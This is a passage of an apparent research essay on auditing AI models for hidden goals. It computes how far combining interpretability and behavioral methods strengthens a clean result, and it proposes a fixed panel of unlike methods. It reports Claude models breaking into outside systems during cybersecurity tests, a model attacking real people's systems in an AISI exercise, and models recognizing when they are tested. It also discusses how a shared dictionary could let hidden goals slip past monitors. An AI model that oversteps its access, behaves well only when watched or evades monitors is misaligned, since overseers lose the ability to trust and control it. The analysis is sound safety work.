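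If a second method with the same error rates also finds nothing, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first method's, the chance that the model has a hidden goal falls to 1.2 percent. Of the 100 models with hidden goals, 9 would pass both tests, along with 729 of the 900 without.

But suppose a fifth of hidden goals are of a kind that neither method can detect. Each method still catches 70 percent overall, so it must catch 87.5 percent of the rest. About 21 of the 100 models with hidden goals then pass both tests, and a model that passes both has a 2.8 percent chance of having a hidden goal.

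| Evidence | Chance of a hidden goal | False alarms if any alarm counts |
|---|---|---|
| One method finds nothing | 3.6% | 10% |
| Two independent methods find nothing | 1.2% | 19% |
| Two methods with a shared blind spot find nothing | 2.8% | 19% |
| One method, improved to 85 percent detection, finds nothing | 1.8% | 10% |

The improved method gives better evidence than the two methods with the shared blind spot, and it raises fewer false alarms. This is a good argument for concentrating on one decomposition, if concentrating would improve it that much. The two methods give better evidence only if their blind spot covers less than about 8 percent of hidden goals. Even if we added more methods with the same 20 percent blind spot, and they caught every hidden goal outside it and never raised a false alarm, clean results would still leave a 2.2 percent chance of a hidden goal.

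If two methods are independent, one alarm and one clean result mean a 21 percent chance of a hidden goal, and two alarms mean 84 percent. When the methods disagree, it therefore makes sense for the auditor to treat the alarm as a reason to investigate rather than as a finding.

### When a different method helps

Philosophers' variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of similar evidence. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) found exceptions to it in *Bayesian Epistemology*. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or gives random results, and the investigator doesn't know which. If one instrument gives the same surprising result twice, its results probably aren't random, so two matching results from one instrument can be stronger evidence than one from each of two instruments.

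Suppose an auditor thinks a method has a 30 percent chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable one would raise an alarm 10 percent of the time. Two alarms from this method raise the chance of a hidden goal from 10 to 83 percent. One alarm from each of two such methods raises it only to 76 percent.

The exception doesn't apply to clean results. An unreliable method finds nothing 90 percent of the time, so finding nothing twice is hardly a sign that the method works. With the same numbers, two clean runs of one method lower the chance of a hidden goal to 6.8 percent, while one clean run of each of two methods lowers it to 4.9 percent. In this probability model, a second method is always better than a second run for supporting the claim that an AI has no hidden goal.

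Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources are often biased, not random. A biased instrument gives the same wrong answer every time. If unreliable instruments are biased, two fully independent instruments always give stronger support than one instrument used twice. But Claveau also found that when instruments are only partly independent, a little more independence doesn't always mean stronger support.

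The errors of interpretability methods seem better described as bias than as random error. If a released dictionary has no feature for a hidden goal, an auditor will not find one by loading the file again.

### Programs that failed together

Methods can also fail together even when different people build them. In the 1980s, some engineers wanted separate teams to write the same critical program and have the versions vote on each answer, assuming the teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defense problem, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million inputs.

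Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent.

In a later analysis with Susan Brilliant, they found that some programmers had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. Voting could still help, but much less than it would if the programs failed independently.

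The second kind of shared failure is more worrying for interpretability because using very different methods doesn't prevent it. Any method that examines activations on ordinary prompts has difficulty detecting a goal that a model pursues only in rare circumstances, whether it breaks the model into neurons, SAE features or something else.

### Which methods count as different

SAEs and transcoders would probably share failures of both kinds. Both rely on a few active features with fixed directions, and they often use the same type of encoder, so both will miss any concept that this encoder can't pick out. Researchers often train them on the same text and use the same language model to label their features. The scores for those labels can also change with the sample of passages. If an SAE and a transcoder both find nothing, that should count for less than the same result from an SAE and a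 method built differently.

Neurons are one candidate, since they need no dictionary and have already helped in audits of model organisms. Activation translators are another, because they don't depend on a few fixed directions being enough. But they aren't fully independent either, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both of their translating models as copies of the model they are studying. This presumably makes the activations easier to read, but if the original model tends to misdescribe or conceal something, the copies could too. Behavioral tests don't use the model's internals. They fail mainly when a model behaves well because it recognizes the test, which has little to do with whether a dictionary lacks a feature.

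Auditors can also vary the data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) imagines a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose masculine words in Spanish. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could be responding to the person being a doctor or to the person being a man, and only the first would make the model biased. Two decompositions tested on this data could both produce a feature labelled "doctor", but their agreement would not show which of the two the feature responds to. A few sentences about women who are doctors and men who aren't would be more useful than a third decomposition.

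Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability can serve as evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They think many current claims fall short, partly because changing a feature often affects several behaviors or works on only some inputs. By their standard, "no hidden goal was found" is a weak claim unless the auditor stated in advance what would count as a hidden goal and where they would look for one.

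### How Anthropic uses interpretability

Anthropic uses interpretability in its system cards, which describe the tests it ran on the models it publishes them with. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the latest of these models, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the model's behavior in an automated audit. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether the model internally treated the situation as a test. On that question, a score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the model's belief that it was being tested to something it chose to do.

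cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43 percent of the transcripts scored at least 6 on this question, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that the system card offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. This is a serious gap, because readers can't work out how much to discount the model's good behavior.

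These scores use internal evidence to check behavioral evidence, so they don't show whether two ways of reading the model's internals would agree. Anthropic made that kind of comparison in its audit of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Activation translators suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then checked their case studies using other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts.

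Using a second method only to confirm what the first one found protects mainly against false alarms. A goal that the first method missed will stay hidden. To make a negative result more trustworthy, researchers would have to run the second method on cases where the first found nothing.

### Searching for incidents

A search for safety incidents can easily miss some, as Anthropic found in 2026. During cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the internet, and they broke into outside companies' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that Anthropic used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed these transcripts only while gathering records for METR, an independent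 group that evaluates AI models.

The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This much wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of all incidents would catch all four about 6 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search. Because a Claude model reviewed the behavior of Claude models, the reviewer may have missed the same things the original models missed.

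A separate incident had a better cross-check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside an independent report by the institute. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks. That experiment doesn't depend on knowing what the model was thinking, so it is useful even to someone who doubts the internal evidence.

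Lindsey lists both investigations as recent work by Anthropic's interpretability team. But the team doesn't yet consider its monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

### Four lines of evidence and an outside review

Interpretability is only one part of Anthropic's case that its models are safe. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere is "very unlikely". (A misaligned model has aims its developers didn't intend.) The report gives four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the current models' training, and an assessment of the models themselves. Alone, each argument supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

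Whether the four arguments add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Four independent arguments, each as strong as one clean result in the earlier example, would reduce a 10 percent chance of misalignment to 0.14 percent, but four that all rested on the same tests would reduce it only to 3.6 percent. The true figure is probably in between. Anthropic's belief that its earlier models were fine, for instance, presumably rests partly on earlier versions of the same assessment.

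In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, because the cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed Anthropic's misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited ability to cause a catastrophe rather than on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

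This is a criticism of the detection rate. A clean result is weak evidence if the method might miss the problem. The conclusion then depends on other evidence, in this case the limits of what the models can do, which will weaken as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not run a second test. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR's conclusions stayed the same. Reviewers who read only a developer's account can find weak arguments in it, but they are unlikely to find a hidden goal that the developer missed.

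### How hard was the test?

In the example, the auditor knew that the method detects 70 percent of hidden goals. In practice, researchers usually estimate the detection rate by planting hidden behaviors in model organisms. The estimate is useful only if real hidden goals are about as hard to find as planted ones.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) found that the difficulty depends heavily on how researchers plant the behavior. The team gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in discussions of the military. Researchers usually plant a quirk by training a finished model further on examples of it. The team compared several versions of this method with a more realistic one, which repeated a stage of the model's ordinary training with less than 2.5 percent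 of the data changed. Some models learned a quirk only by imitating the answers of another model that had it.

A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Large differences in how easily the quirks were caught remained. The table shows how often an investigator identified the quirk using activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about activations.

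| How the model got its quirk | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Small changes to the data in an ordinary training stage | 10.8% |
| Imitating a model with the quirk, average | 16.3% |
| Imitating a model whose ordinary training data had been changed | 4.8% |

If these two percentages were detection rates for hidden goals, failing to find one would be very weak evidence that a model has none. Even with no false alarms, it would lower a 10 percent chance of a hidden goal to 6.1 percent at the first rate and to 9.0 percent at the second. The two rates are based on an AI judge's verdicts, so they aren't quite detection rates, but they show how much a safety claim can depend on which model organisms the developer used.

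Other choices had less predictable effects. Changing the order of the training data made little difference. Mixing in unrelated data sometimes made quirks harder to find and sometimes easier, although earlier work had found that it reliably made them harder to find. Switching the base model could change which training method produced the hardest test.

The other three methods in the main results also did worse on models that had learned by imitation. One steered the model with the difference between its activations and those of an earlier version, and the other two converted that difference into words. The activation oracles also used such differences, so all four methods relied on an earlier version of the model without the quirk, and they did worse without one. An auditor who counted them as four independent checks would be overconfident. They didn't fail in exactly the same cases, though.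 In the Italian food family, for example, the oracles failed after the realistic training, but one of the two methods that produce words still worked.

Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs, but left them out of the main results because they could hardly tell the signal from noise. They ran each model on prompts unrelated to its quirk, took the SAE features that were more active than in the original model, and counted how many had labels related to the quirk. To measure the noise, they made the same count on models with a different quirk. Only one of 12 models scored above the noise level, at 0.062 compared with 0.057.

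The SAEs did better when the prompts concerned the right topic. All five submarine models then passed, but an auditor would already have to suspect that military topics mattered. This is disappointing because SAEs are supposed to be most useful for finding what nobody has thought to look for. The result is also narrow, since the researchers tested models with about a billion parameters, used a single Gemma Scope 2 dictionary with 16,384 features and labels from Neuronpedia, and estimated each noise level from only seven scores. A larger dictionary or better labels might have improved the results.

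They recommend testing every interpretability method on model organisms made in many ways, including by imitation, which produces difficult ones with little effort. Researchers should also report how often each model shows its quirk. This would improve the evidence under any policy on decompositions, because even an auditor who uses only one method needs to know how often that method fails.

### The case for choosing methods in advance

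Auditors who can choose a method after seeing the results can choose the one that gives the answer they want. Suppose an auditor tries two independent methods with the original error rates and reports a clean result if either finds nothing. A reader who is told about only one method will think the chance of a hidden goal is 3.6 percent, when it is actually 5.4 percent. With five methods, the chance is 8.5 percent, so the clean result provides almost no evidence against a hidden goal.

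This can happen even when the auditor is honest. When an SAE flags a problem and a probe doesn't, there are always reasons to distrust the SAE, such as a poorly labeled feature or one that may not reappear with another seed. Each decision might look reasonable, but auditors who look for flaws only in unwelcome results will miss hidden goals. This is the main danger of letting every group choose freely among several decompositions.

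Medicine has had a similar problem. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed large US-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only two did. Other things changed in those years too, but the drop is large enough to suggest that free choice of outcomes had contributed to the earlier positive results.

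Researchers can also run a fixed procedure on hundreds of model organisms and measure its error rates, which they can't do for an auditor's judgment about which method to trust. Fixing the procedure makes results comparable over time. The rise in evaluation awareness from 32 to 43 percent is informative only if the scoring stayed the same from one model to the next.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the field isn't ready for auditing. Companies don't usually make standardized safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether a model does well on a company's alignment tests because it is safe or because training taught it to pass them.

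If every audit uses the same dictionary, a developer might repeatedly adjust a model until the features linked to a worrying goal stop activating. They could stop because the goal is gone, or because the model now represents it in a way the dictionary doesn't capture. This could happen without anyone intending it. It is a problem for any fixed procedure, especially one that relies on a single decomposition. A fixed procedure can also prevent auditors from following up on something odd they notice during an audit.

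A reasonable solution to the second problem is for auditors to run the fixed procedure first and report every result, then explore as they like and report that part separately. Guidelines like those Lan and colleagues propose could require this without specifying which methods the procedure should include.

### A fixed panel of unlike methods

Auditors could get many of the benefits of both variety and a fixed procedure by agreeing in advance on a small panel of very different methods, such as an SAE, an activation translator and a set of behavioral tests. They would also agree in advance on how to handle conflicting results, then run every method on every model and publish all the results.

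The rule for resolving disagreements between methods strongly affects the result. The next table assumes three independent methods, each with a 70 percent detection rate and a 10 percent false alarm rate.

| Rule | Hidden goals detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One method alone | 70% | 10% |
| Any of the three raises an alarm | 97% | 27% |
| At least two of the three raise an alarm | 78% | 3% |

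Requiring two alarms improves on a single method in both columns. But a hidden goal is serious enough that auditors would probably want to investigate every alarm, and that would mean investigating 27 percent of the models that have no hidden goal, which is a lot. A sensible compromise is to investigate after one alarm and delay the release after two. If all three methods found nothing, the chance of a hidden goal would fall from 10 percent to 0.4 percent.

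Those figures assume that the methods fail independently. Knight and Leveson's programs show that this assumption isn't safe, so auditors would have to measure how often the methods fail together. Suppose two methods each miss 30 of 100 model organisms. If their failures are unrelated, about nine models should be missed by both. If 21 are, the methods share a blind spot like the one in the earlier example, and replacing one of them would probably help more than improving it. Researchers who publish a new method could report this overlap along with its accuracy. If a mediocre method catches what the others miss, it may deserve a place on the panel ahead of a more accurate method that misses the same models they do.

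Researchers would measure the overlap on model organisms, so it has the same weakness as the detection rates. Methods that miss different planted quirks might all miss a real goal that developed over a long training run. It would therefore be wise to choose methods with different assumptions, even if their measured overlap is no lower.

A panel of methods could still become outdated, or developers could learn to satisfy it. Auditors could replace one method at a time, running the old and new methods together during each change to keep results from different years comparable. They could also withhold one method from the teams that train the models. Both precautions would take considerable work, and running a panel of three methods already takes more work than running one.

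Outside auditors would also need the model's activations to run such a panel. Jurkovic and colleagues didn't have these, but they expect future reviews to work under different terms because Anthropic has announced that it will give independent evaluators more access.
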